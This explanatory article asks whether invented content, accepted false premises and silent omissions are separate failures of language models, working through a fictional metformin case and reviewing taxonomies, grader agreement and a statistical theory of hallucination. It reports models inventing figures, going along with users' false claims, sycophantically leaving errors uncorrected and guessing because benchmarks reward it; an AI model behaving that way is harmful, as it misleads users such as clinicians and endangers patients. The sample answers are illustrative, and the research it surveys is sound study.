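# Invented content, accepted false premises and silent omissions: are they separate failures of language models?

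## What are the three failures, and how can they be told apart in a single answer?

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user types. Their answers usually read well whether or not they are right, and can mislead a reader in several ways. The model may make something up, which researchers often call confabulation. It may accept a mistake in the user's message (premise acceptance). Or it may give an answer that is true but leaves out something the reader needed (omission).

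Many authors call some or all of these failures "hallucination" and report a single error rate for them. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited the text-based papers with that word in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. If the failures have different causes, a single rate can hide how each one changes. A training method might lower the rate by making a model invent less, while the model accepts as many false premises as before or omits more. Checking for this requires definitions precise enough that two people reading the same answer count the same failures in it.

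### One record, one question, four sets

Suppose a doctor gives a model this (fictional) patient record:

> Woman, 61, type 2 diabetes. Dr Hall stopped metformin in March because of poor kidney function (eGFR 26). No known allergies.

The eGFR is a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Metformin is a very common diabetes drug, but the FDA, the US drug regulator, says doctors should not give it to patients with an eGFR below 30 because it can cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that can kill. The doctor then types: "What should I prescribe instead of metformin, since it was stopped for her allergy?"

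Four sets are enough to describe what can go wrong. *C* holds the claims in the answer, each a single checkable statement. *E* holds the evidence, which here is the record plus settled medical knowledge. *P* holds what the user's message presupposes. *R* holds the facts that a competent answer must contain. The main one here is that her kidneys work poorly and the new drug has to be prescribed with that in mind.

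A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many expressions that carry one. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them, and names and definite descriptions presuppose that the thing they refer to exists. Presuppositions typically survive when a statement becomes a question, so a question can carry a falsehood without asserting anything. The doctor's question correctly presupposes that the patient was on metformin and came off it, but falsely presupposes that she has an allergy and that the allergy was the reason. Here, *P* also includes anything the message asserts outright. Most real questions have only true presuppositions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, point out that many test sets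 contain far more false-premise questions than users naturally ask.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes the closest published scheme to this one. It breaks an answer into claims and checks each against a "reference world", which can be a document, a database or the real world. It also specifies which part of that world the model can see and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The conflict rule can change the verdict. Suppose a model is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. That reply is an error if the passage takes precedence and correct if the real world does. In the metformin case, the record takes precedence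 over the doctor's message. But the definition covers only claims that the answer states, so it has nothing corresponding to *R*.

### The three failures as relations between the sets

An answer confabulates when *C* contains a claim that *E* does not support and that the user did not supply:

> Dr Hall stopped metformin because of her kidneys, not an allergy. Her last HbA1c was 8.9%, so she needs an effective replacement. Semaglutide would suit her, and its dose does not depend on kidney function.

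HbA1c is a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, and the record contains no such figure. The rest of the answer is fine, since it corrects the doctor and mentions the kidneys. The number might happen to be right, and under Liu and colleagues' definition it would count as "unknown", so the label would not apply. The wider definition seems better for a medical record, where an unsupported number can affect treatment whether or not it matches the true one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses one of its four question types to test whether a model fabricates a value absent from a supplied document. By contrast, if the eGFR of 26 in the record were a typing mistake and the answer repeated it, the answer would be wrong but the model would have invented nothing.

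Premise acceptance occurs when *P* contains something that *E* contradicts, the model answers the question anyway, and nothing in *C* conflicts with the false assumption:

> Because she is allergic to metformin, she should avoid it and any combination tablet that contains it. Her eGFR is 26, so the replacement has to be safe for weak kidneys. Semaglutide would suit her.

The false allergy came from the doctor, not the model. The prescription is the same as before, but the harm is different because her file may now list an allergy she never had.

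A correction can be implicit. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a grading prompt that gives credit for explicit or implicit challenges, including a suitable reframing of the question. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a separate class for silent correction, where the answer gets the facts right without addressing the false claim. An example is "Poor kidney function ended her metformin, so semaglutide would suit her." This answer never mentions the allergy, but it conflicts with it, so it does not count as acceptance. In practice, silent correction is hard to distinguish from hedged compliance. When Chen and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human annotators on 200 responses, the two agreed 93.5% of the time on whether the model had corrected the error. On the finer four-way labels, 68% of the disagreements were between silent correction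 and hedged compliance.

An omission occurs when *R* contains a fact that *C* lacks and nothing in the answer signals the gap:

> The record shows no allergy to metformin or to anything else. Semaglutide is a common choice in type 2 diabetes.

Both sentences are true, but this may be the most dangerous answer so far. The doctor has just learned that the supposed reason for stopping metformin was wrong, and could reasonably conclude that the patient can restart it. If the answer had added "check her kidney function first", the omission label would not apply. A vague phrase such as "given her history" would not be enough to avoid the label. Under the grading instructions in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), lost specificity also counts as omission, such as writing "antibiotic given" when the source names the drug, dose and interval.

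One answer can fail in all three ways:

> Because of her metformin allergy she needs a drug from another class. With an HbA1c of 8.9%, semaglutide would suit her.

An answer can receive more than one label because each label applies to a separate part of it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes human coders applying both codes when an answer was incomplete and also incorrect. Mixed cases are common. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) reviews 240 responses in which two models had supported a user's false claim. In 43% of them, the models presented evidence selectively, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, they fabricated evidence, almost always where the user had demanded evidence-based writing. The 43% combines omission with distortion, so it can't be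 read as an omission rate, but the study does show accepted false premises occurring alongside the other two failures.

### Omission needs a standard of what matters

A checker needs only the record to find the invented HbA1c or the false allergy. Both checks test whether something is true or supported, and *E* settles that once people have agreed which source takes precedence. Finding an omission also takes a judgement, because comparing an answer with the evidence yields a long list of absent facts, and somebody has to decide which of them the reader needed. For example, the record gives the patient's age and the month in which Dr Hall stopped the drug. None of the answers above mentions that month, March, and nobody would call that a failure. The decision changes with the question, even when the record stays the same. If the doctor had asked only whether the patient has any allergies,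 the kidneys would no longer belong in *R*.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in AI-written notes of medical consultations. It defines omission as information the consultation established that the note fails to record, but accepts that a concise note can legitimately leave some of it out. When two leading models graded the same details by importance, their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.177 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Two graders using a written rubric reached 0.662, though this run used a different pair of models and a different set of items, so the comparison is imperfect. An independent clinician who later applied the rubric blind gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases and was one grade off in the rest. This suggests that people and models can agree about what matters when they have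 a written standard.

Without such a standard, the usual scores miss the problem. Claim precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct, and claim recall is the share of the required facts that the answer contains. The answer that never mentions the kidneys has perfect precision. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports that FActScore, a precision score, was about the same for normal responses and for responses missing key information. Recall is the natural remedy, but *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes that a recall measure has to account for relevance, so the question of who writes *R* remains.

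### A rule for border cases

Some answers seem to belong under two headings. The first step in classifying them is to deal with the user's false assumptions. The next is to set aside every claim that the evidence supports or that follows from what the user said. Any remaining claim is confabulation. The last step is to compare the answer with *R*.

A doctor asks a model, "How severe was her allergic reaction to metformin?" about a patient who never had one. The model answers, "Moderate, with a rash on both arms." There was no reaction, so the model has accepted a false premise. It has also confabulated, because neither the doctor nor the record mentioned a rash. The answer "Severe enough for Dr Hall to stop the drug" would count only as premise acceptance, since it repeats what the doctor already believed.

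Liu and colleagues give a similar case. A user says that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital, although a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. The model took the country and its location from the user and added the capital's name and the population itself.

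Published counts often merge accepting a false premise with inventing detail. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) put 110 false-premise questions to Apple's on-device model and report "confident confabulation" on 69% of them. Their grader gave that label to any substantive answer with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Under the rule used here, the 69% is primarily a rate of premise acceptance, and it does not show how many of those answers also added invented detail. The grading prompt in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) likewise counts claims about non-existent entities as hallucinations.

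The other hard case is a correction that the model could have made but left out. Suppose the model replies, "Because of her metformin allergy, try semaglutide," when the record shows that the true reason to avoid metformin is her kidneys. This answer gets both labels because it accepts the false premise and omits the kidneys. Every accepted premise leaves some correction unsaid, so if every unsaid correction counted as an omission, premise acceptance would be a kind of omission by definition and no experiment could separate the two. We therefore write *R* for the question without the false assumption: "What should I prescribe instead of metformin?" A competent answer to that question has to mention the kidneys, but it does not have to mention that she has no allergy. So the earlier answer, which cited her eGFR of 26 but went along with the allergy, counts as premise acceptance alone.

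### From label to cause: the knowledge test

A label describes the output but doesn't identify its cause. When an answer never mentions the kidneys, we can't tell from the text alone whether the model missed that line of the record or picked it up and still wrote a short answer without it.

A quick first check is to give the model the same record and ask only, "Why did Dr Hall stop metformin?" If it answers poor kidney function, it can retrieve the fact, and something about the original request kept the fact out of the first answer. If it still answers allergy, or guesses, ignorance or misreading becomes the more likely explanation.

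Chen and colleagues built a large version of this test from 300 false premises. They presented each one alone and again inside a routine task request, with some background about the user, a required format and an instruction discouraging extra commentary. One example was a request for the key features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008". Given only this sentence, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that customers first got the car in 2012, but when the sentence came with a request for a literature review in formal academic prose, the model wrote about the 2008 launch as fact. Chen and colleagues use the term "correction suppression" for this pattern, in which a model corrects a false premise presented alone but complies when the same premise is part of a task.

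Passing this test is strong evidence that the model knows the fact, because the isolated prompt still contains the false premise, and the model has to recall the fact and use it to correct the user. Failing is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know it. Chen and colleagues treat a model that accepts the premise in both settings as lacking the knowledge. That seems too quick, since the model might well give the right year if asked plainly when the Model S launched.

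A model can get even a plain question wrong just because of how it is worded. Kim and colleagues therefore ask each question many times, using paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions and different settings for how the model picks its words. With about ten paraphrases, two small models correctly answered 62% of the questions they had got wrong under at least one condition. Extra paraphrases can only raise that number, so the test can show that a model is able to reach a fact but can never quite show that it is unable to. A model that passes may also still get the question wrong most of the time. For the median question that passed, one model answered correctly on only 17% of 30 paraphrases and the other on 13%.

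Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that persist under every rephrasing. Their definition is narrower than the one used here, which depends only on what the answer contains and not on whether the model could answer correctly if asked differently. They call the recoverable errors "semantic illusions", a term from an old experiment on people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. In the terms used here, they accept a false premise but would pass the knowledge test.

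Researchers also look for causes inside the model. They train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict some property of its behaviour, such as whether it is about to correct the user. In steering, they add to or scale those activations while the model runs, without retraining it, to see whether its behaviour changes. Chen and colleagues, for example, took the average difference between a model's activations when it corrected an error and when it complied, then added that difference to the activations at a middle layer.

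To grade outputs in bulk, most studies use an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to check the first one's answers. The difficulty of this task depends on what the judge receives. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, the judge gets the false presupposition and the correct information, and only has to check whether the answer addresses them. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested got a transcript and a note, and had to work out what was missing.

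### Lying, sycophancy and hallucination

None of the three labels implies lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will believe it. By this definition, omissions and honest errors are not lies.

Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, partly overlaps with accepting false premises. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts 70 papers into eight kinds of behaviour. One of these, with 11 papers, is leaving a user's flawed premise uncorrected, while others include praise, emotional validation and the selective omission of alternatives. A model may also accept a false premise without being sycophantic, for example because of a formatting instruction,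 when there is no sign that the user cares about being right.

"Hallucination" is the least precise of these terms. Most authors use it for false or unsupported statements, which include confabulation and any false premise that the answer accepts and repeats. Some use it more broadly. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy built for training detectors, also lists "information omission" as a type of hallucination.

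## Do published error taxonomies separate the three?

The best-known taxonomy of hallucinations comes from research on automatic summaries, where researchers check whether a summary agrees with its source document. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds information missing from the source. Surveys still use both terms, but the meaning of "extrinsic" has shifted. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines extrinsic errors as those inconsistent with the training data or with reality. Cossio also separates factuality (whether the output is correct) from faithfulness (whether it keeps to the input).

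Omission fits neither category, whichever definition of "extrinsic" applies. Both categories describe something wrong with a claim, so a checker can apply them only to claims the answer makes. The answer that told the doctor there was no allergy, recommended semaglutide and never mentioned the kidneys passes, because it contradicts nothing in the record and adds nothing false.

Premise acceptance does fit the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction, but the same behavior can fall into either category depending on the input. An answer that accepts the doctor's mistake about the allergy contradicts the record, so it is intrinsic. If there is no record and a user asks about the Tesla Model S that supposedly launched in 2008, an answer that accepts the date agrees with the only input but conflicts with reality, so it is extrinsic in Cossio's sense. Faithfulness is an even worse guide, because the user's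 message is part of the input, and a model that accepts the error is fully faithful to it.

### When the source is always right

Error taxonomies give omission its own category mainly for tasks where a model rewrites a source, because the source shows what the answer should contain. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models short lists of statements about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to express everything on each list in a sentence or two. Some lists were true. In others, the researchers had substituted wrong or fictional entities, for example changing the date of the Battle of White Mountain from 1620 to 2013.

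A judge model then marked errors in six categories, and one output could fall into several:

- the wrong language, or no real sentence at all
- unsupported information, which the paper calls hallucination
- a reversed relation
- a missing fact
- a wrong relation
- a wrong entity

By the main judge's count, the large models made each kind of error in at most 1.3% of outputs. When the small models took a list to be factual, they left something out in 9.7% of outputs and added something unsupported in 3.6%. When they took it for fiction, they left something out in 7.1% and added something unsupported in 12.8%. Omission was therefore less common and invention more common when the models took the list for fiction, which a single error rate would have hidden. However, a second judge's counts differed from these.

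The scheme has no category for premise acceptance and could not have one, because the judge must treat every listed fact as true, however absurd. A sentence that dates a battle to 2013 therefore gets full marks. When Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620 instead, the judge counted it as an error.

In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant for ten types of error. Seven types count as hallucination and two as incompleteness. One of the seven covers explanations from outside the conversation, including corrections of what a speaker said, so a summary that corrects a speaker's mistake without saying so counts as hallucinating. This is reasonable if the job is to record a conversation, but a model that learned to avoid hallucination in this sense would learn to leave false statements uncorrected.

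The tenth type, "viewpoint distortion", belongs to neither group. The summary presents a speaker's claim as fact, as when the assistant in the chat says it is looking up a recipe and the summary reports that it did. This is the closest type in either scheme to premise acceptance, because the model repeats someone's claim as true. The annotators found it in 20.8% of summaries. Ramnath and colleagues keep it separate because they consider it subjective. In their view, it is harmless in small talk but a problem when a bank's client is speaking.

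Viewpoint distortion also shows why dropped qualifiers are hard to classify. If a model drops "the customer said that" from a sentence, what remains is a stronger claim than the source supports. When the conversation is the only evidence, that claim is a confabulation under the definitions used here, even though the model produced it by leaving words out.

Substitutions cause a related difficulty. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) built a test set of synthetic financial texts with near-identical company names and similar figures to see whether models would mix them up when summarising. If a summary attributes one bank's fine to another, it adds a false claim and omits a true one, but a single "hallucination" label covers both. Kochelka and colleagues give a clearer example, in which the input gave PIENAP as the short name of Austria and the model Tiny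 Aya wrote a general description of Austria instead. The paper classifies this as hallucination, although the output also omitted the short name.

Even when a taxonomy labels omission separately, the rate depends on what counts as an omission and is hard to interpret without that definition. In the same set of conversation summaries, 29.7% missed at least one whole turn other than a greeting, and 73.4% missed at least one detail. Ramnath and colleagues call the stricter standard unrealistic.

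### Finer divisions of invented content

Three other taxonomies from 2026 deal mostly with content that the model supplies itself. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) bases its categories on what a detector can measure without access to the model. It uses a sentence encoder, a program that represents each text as a point on a high-dimensional sphere and places texts with similar wording and topics close together. An answer counts as unfaithful if its angle to the question is smaller than its angle to the supplied document. An answer is a confabulation if it falls outside the region where sensible replies to the question lie, for example because it invents an institution. A wrong answer inside that region, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, is a "factual error within frame".

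The invented HbA1c of 8.9% would probably not be a confabulation by this definition, because a sensible answer about diabetes would contain that kind of blood-test figure. Marín's own data have the same problem. One person without expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory, and Marín calls all the wrong answers confabulations, even though some used exactly the vocabulary of a correct answer. For example, when asked about a type of American retirement account, the person made up a flat 15% withdrawal tax in ordinary financial language.

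A simple test of similarity to the question identified the true answer 87.8% of the time in subjects where the inventions tended to bring in foreign vocabulary. In technical subjects with a fixed template for answers, it was right 56.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So Marín's boundary reflects how easily an encoder can detect an error. That is useful for building a detector but does little to explain why the model made the error. The scheme doesn't cover omissions or users' false assumptions.

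*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) takes its categories from clinical psychology. In 1987 Kopelman studied patients with Alzheimer's disease or Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder, and distinguished two kinds of confabulation. Spontaneous confabulation is confident, elaborate and coherent, while provoked confabulation consists of briefer wrong answers to direct questions. The paper estimates the difference from the model's uncertainty about its next word, how much it elaborates, and the gap between its reported and actual confidence.

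The test used 200 answers from a small model to trivia questions. With its reasoning mode on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them, 29% spontaneously and 37% in the provoked style. With reasoning off, it refused 69%. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 3% to 17%, which a benchmark would have recorded as a modest improvement, even though the model also went from refusing most questions to inventing answers to most of them.

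An error counts as "provoked" if it comes in response to a direct question, whether or not the question is misleading. Both labels describe styles of confabulation and don't indicate whether the user was mistaken.

The word "premise" can mislead in the same way. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) draws on First Proof, a set of ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own research, and on the mathematicians' reports of how AI systems failed at them. One failure mode is "premise smuggling", in which the model itself asserts a substantial claim without proof or citation and builds on it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated that two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, called this a fundamental result, and reasoned correctly from it to the wrong conclusion. The claim is false in three dimensions,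 which was the point of the question.

The model itself supplied that premise, so it is confabulation under the definitions used here. Neither training a model to challenge its users nor checking citations would help. Across eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the audit confirmed no fabricated citation but found at least one smuggled premise in every proof.

Another of the paper's failure modes, the "local-to-global compatibility gap", is effectively omission, though not labelled as such. Each step of the proof works in its own small region, but the model never checks that the steps fit together. A competent proof has to contain that check, and this one reads as if it were complete. The remaining mode, in which the model silently solves an easier problem, is harder to classify. Omission is the closest label, because everything the user asked for is missing and the answer gives no sign of it,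 but a reader would more naturally say that the model answered the wrong question.

### Omission as a form of sycophancy

Of these schemes, only the one in the review by Ye and colleagues has a category that clearly matches premise acceptance. It divides sycophancy by what the model responds to (the user's factual claims, opinions, traits or emotions) and by whether the sycophancy is open or implicit. The matching category is implicit sycophancy towards a factual claim, in which the model leaves a flawed premise uncorrected. Implicit sycophancy towards an opinion covers framing, selective evidence and the omission of alternatives, and 16 of the 70 papers study it. The largest group, with 44 papers, covers models that openly contradict a correct answer to side with a user's error.

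Omission counts here only if it favours the user's leaning. Leaving out a patient's weak kidneys does not favour any leaning of the doctor's, so the most dangerous answer in the metformin example would not count. The line between the two implicit categories is also unclear. When a user makes a false factual claim and the model omits the evidence against it, the subject is factual but the method is selective evidence. The paper's grid lists selective evidence under opinions, while its discussion gives selectively presented facts as an example of the factual category.

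Merging such behaviours has already produced contradictory results. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks that are both described as measuring sycophancy. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way when the user disputes a fact, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice.

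In the terms used here, the main schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Confabulation | Premise acceptance | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cossio | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Either, depending on the source | No place |
| Kochelka and colleagues | Mainly unsupported information | Correct behaviour | Missing fact |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Several hallucination types | Nearest is viewpoint distortion | Missed turn or missed detail |
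| Marín | Split between confabulation and factual error | No place | No place |
| Banerjee and Bhattacharjee | Fabricated citation, premise smuggling | No place | Nearest is the compatibility gap |
| Ye and colleagues | No place of its own | Uncorrected premise | Only if it favours the user |

### A border case: the on-device audit

Pandey and colleagues' audit of Apple's on-device model is a good test of whether these boundaries matter in practice. The model confidently answered 69.1% of the false-premise questions and refused only one of 150 ordinary questions (0.7%). Pandey and colleagues conclude that the failure is specific to false premises.

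The control questions don't quite show that, because they establish only that the model seldom refuses ordinary questions, not that it answers them well. On a separate set of 2,900 factual questions, 67.9% of its answers were confident and wrong. A model that habitually answered everything would produce roughly this pattern even if false premises had no special effect on it. That habit can't fully explain the results, though, since the model declined or challenged 30.9% of the false premises.

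The other models in the audit give better evidence that two failures are involved. Google's Gemma 3 4B was confidently wrong on 66.0% of the factual questions, almost as often as Apple's model, but it gave confident answers to only 26.4% of the false-premise questions. For Ministral 3B the figures were 54.3% and 7.3%. If both tests measured one tendency to make things up, Gemma and Apple's model would probably not score so similarly on one and differ by more than 40 points on the other. However, the models were tested under different conditions. Apple's model ran on the user's device and had to fill in a structured response format, which may have discouraged objections, while the others ran through a hosted service.

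The 69.1% is mainly premise acceptance, and how much confabulation comes with it depends on the questions. The paper's example of a false premise is a question about a property of something that does not exist. A model that gives a specific answer both accepts that the thing exists and invents the property. In the metformin question, by contrast, a model can accept the false allergy and still recommend a sensible drug without inventing anything.

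Another result in the audit suggests that the model often invented details. Pandey and colleagues asked it each question five times and withheld the answer when the replies disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, this cut confident answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. The user's false assumption was the same each time, so a model that only repeated it should have given consistent answers. The disagreement probably came from details that the model invented anew in each reply. But the method also withheld most answers to ordinary factual questions, so disagreement alone can't prove that a particular answer contained invented details.

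The grading method may make the 69.1% slightly too high. The grader checked for set phrases that decline the question or challenge the premise, and the two outcomes together account for all 110 questions. An answer that corrected the premise without saying so would therefore have counted as confabulation unless it contained one of those phrases.

Pawar and colleagues' test of questions about long documents has the same ambiguity. Each set of five questions ends with one that the document cannot answer, and the test counts any reply other than "Not provided in context" as hallucination. One such question asks which software tools a piece of banking guidance recommends for checking models, which presupposes that the guidance recommends some. A language model that names a tool has both accepted that assumption and invented the tool, and the score cannot separate the two errors.

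### Which boundaries can people apply?

Agreement figures are scarcer than taxonomies, and most of them don't measure whether coders can tell the three failures apart. In Ye's review, two of its authors independently assigned the 70 papers to categories and agreed 88.3% of the time. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, because most papers belong to only one or two of the eight categories, so two coders will often agree that a category does not apply. If the figure counts each paper-and-category decision separately, chance alone would give about 64% agreement, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be roughly 0.67. That is respectable, but the two coders had designed the scheme together, so others might agree less often.

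Agreement among outsiders was much lower. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.184, where 1 means that the ratings reflect only real differences between the behaviours. The average of all 106 experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.960. The field as a whole therefore ranks the behaviours consistently, but one expert's ratings are a poor guide to that ranking, and evaluations rarely have 106 annotators.

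For the six error categories of Kochelka and colleagues there is no human check at all. Four annotators scored 648 outputs for overall faithfulness, with one final score each, and did not label the categories. Two judge models did label them, and their results point in opposite directions. On the small models' outputs for lists they took to be factual, the judges reported:

| Judge | Unsupported information | Missing facts |
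|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.0% | 3.2% |

Judged by Kimi, small models mainly leave things out, whereas judged by DeepSeek, they mainly make things up. There is some reason to prefer Kimi, because its overall scores were closer to human scores on a sample set aside for checking. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.711, against 0.350 for DeepSeek. But a judge can agree with humans about how bad an output is and still disagree about what is wrong with it. Substitutions may explain part of the difference between the judges, since one can record the missing fact and the other the fact that replaced it. The judges came much closer on how often a model failed to write a proper sentence in the right language, putting the rate at 36.2% and 37.6% for Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany.

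The other checks are weaker. *The Character of Confabulation* reports a kappa of 0.71 between its automatic method and 50 hand-labelled examples, which does not show that two people would label those examples alike. One reader listed the smuggled premises in the eight mathematical proofs. A second reader could well have produced a different list, because deciding which claims are substantial enough to need proof is a matter of judgement, much like deciding what a summary has to include.

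People and models seem to agree better when they have something definite to look for. Chen and colleagues' grader, for example, rarely disagreed with human annotators about whether the model had corrected the user. In the dialogue study, GPT-5 identified summaries that skipped a whole turn with 83% balanced accuracy, but those that changed a speaker's meaning with 55%, where 50% is chance. It did better on omissions because the rule specified exactly what had to be there. The other three judges scored 55% to 64% on skipped turns, so a clear rule is not enough for every model.

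The label for accepted false premises therefore seems usable as long as graders only have to decide whether the answer corrects the user. The omission label is usable when someone has written down what the answer must contain. Labels are least reliable when graders must choose only one for an error that fits two, such as a swapped figure or a dropped qualifier, so it is safer to let both apply in those cases. None of these studies had two people label the same answers for all three failures, so how often they would disagree is still unknown.

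## Why do models invent content?

The most influential explanation is statistical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that some false statements are unavoidable after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Later stages could remove many of these errors, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn. The paper uses "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, which includes confabulation but also mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

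### Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

In a hypothetical test, half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are falsehoods picked at random from a large set *F* of plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Kalai and colleagues count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*F*|, where |*F*| is the number of falsehoods in *F*.

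Suppose the model wrongly accepts 10% of the falsehoods. It must then also write falsehoods at least 10% of the time, because each one that it accepted has a probability above 1/|*F*|. Now suppose it wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text. If its probabilities match the text overall, about 10% of its own output also lies below the cut-off. Very little of that output can be valid, because valid statements are few compared with falsehoods and each of these has a tiny probability. The rest must be false. Adding the two effects gives the main inequality:

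> *g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*F*| − *δ*

Here *g* is the share of the model's output that is false, *m* is the share of test statements it misjudges, and *V* is the set of valid statements. The share of false output is at least twice the share of misjudged statements, minus two corrections. The 2 appears because each kind of mistake concerns only half of the test.

The first correction is small whenever there are many more wrong responses than valid ones. A birthday question has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is about half a percent. The second, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of real text above it. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, because when the gap is large, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would make the model's output match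 the text better.

The inequality therefore applies to models that imitate text well. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly miscalibrated, because real text doesn't answer every question that way. This is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, can say that hallucinations are not inevitable.

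### Facts seen once show how many are missing

A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, contrast these patterns with one-off details, for which errors are unavoidable. For example, a person's name or job doesn't predict their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can do no better than guess.

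Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using an idea from Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of the birthday statements in similar new text will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A well-calibrated model still produces dates for these people as often as real text does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

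The error rate on such facts is therefore at least the share seen once, minus a term for the number of possible wrong answers, a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples, and *δ*. With a billion examples, the sampling term is about half a percentage point. The number of facts seen once matters because it indicates how many other facts the training text left out. The bound doesn't imply that models get the once-seen facts wrong, and a model may well memorise them.

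The proof assumes that the facts are random and independent, that the training text contains no errors, and that users ask about the same things the text discusses. Real text contains errors, which would tend to raise the rate.

### A controlled test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of this bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence using only the item before it, on 10,000 lists of film facts (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). As the share of facts seen exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

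They then trained four small language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. The share of facts that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again made up less when it was low. The main measure came from biographies that the models wrote freely, with no user whose mistake they could have accepted, so it is close to a pure rate of confabulation.

The paper's best-known result, a reduction of up to 40% in false output, comes from a different experiment. Miao and Kearns held the once-seen share at 27.65% and, late in the training of T5-Small, repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This made the model overconfident about the repeated examples, which raised *δ* and so lowered the floor in the inequality. The result supports the part of the theory about calibration, while the evidence about rare facts comes from the earlier comparisons.

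The effect was also much weaker in GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Late repetition made both GPT-2 models invent more, and early repetition reduced invention by only 8–10%. Repetition also held back T5-Small's accuracy on direct questions, which stayed roughly level but kept improving under ordinary training. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained this way may bring up the repeated facts too often, so some of the drop in invention may come from writing about fewer things.

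### Why a model guesses when it could abstain

Pretraining explains why a model has no reliable answer to some questions, but not why it fails to say so after further training. To explain that failure, Kalai and colleagues look at how benchmarks award points. Suppose a model is 30% confident in its best answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, more than abstaining, so the model should guess, and the same is true at 1% confidence.

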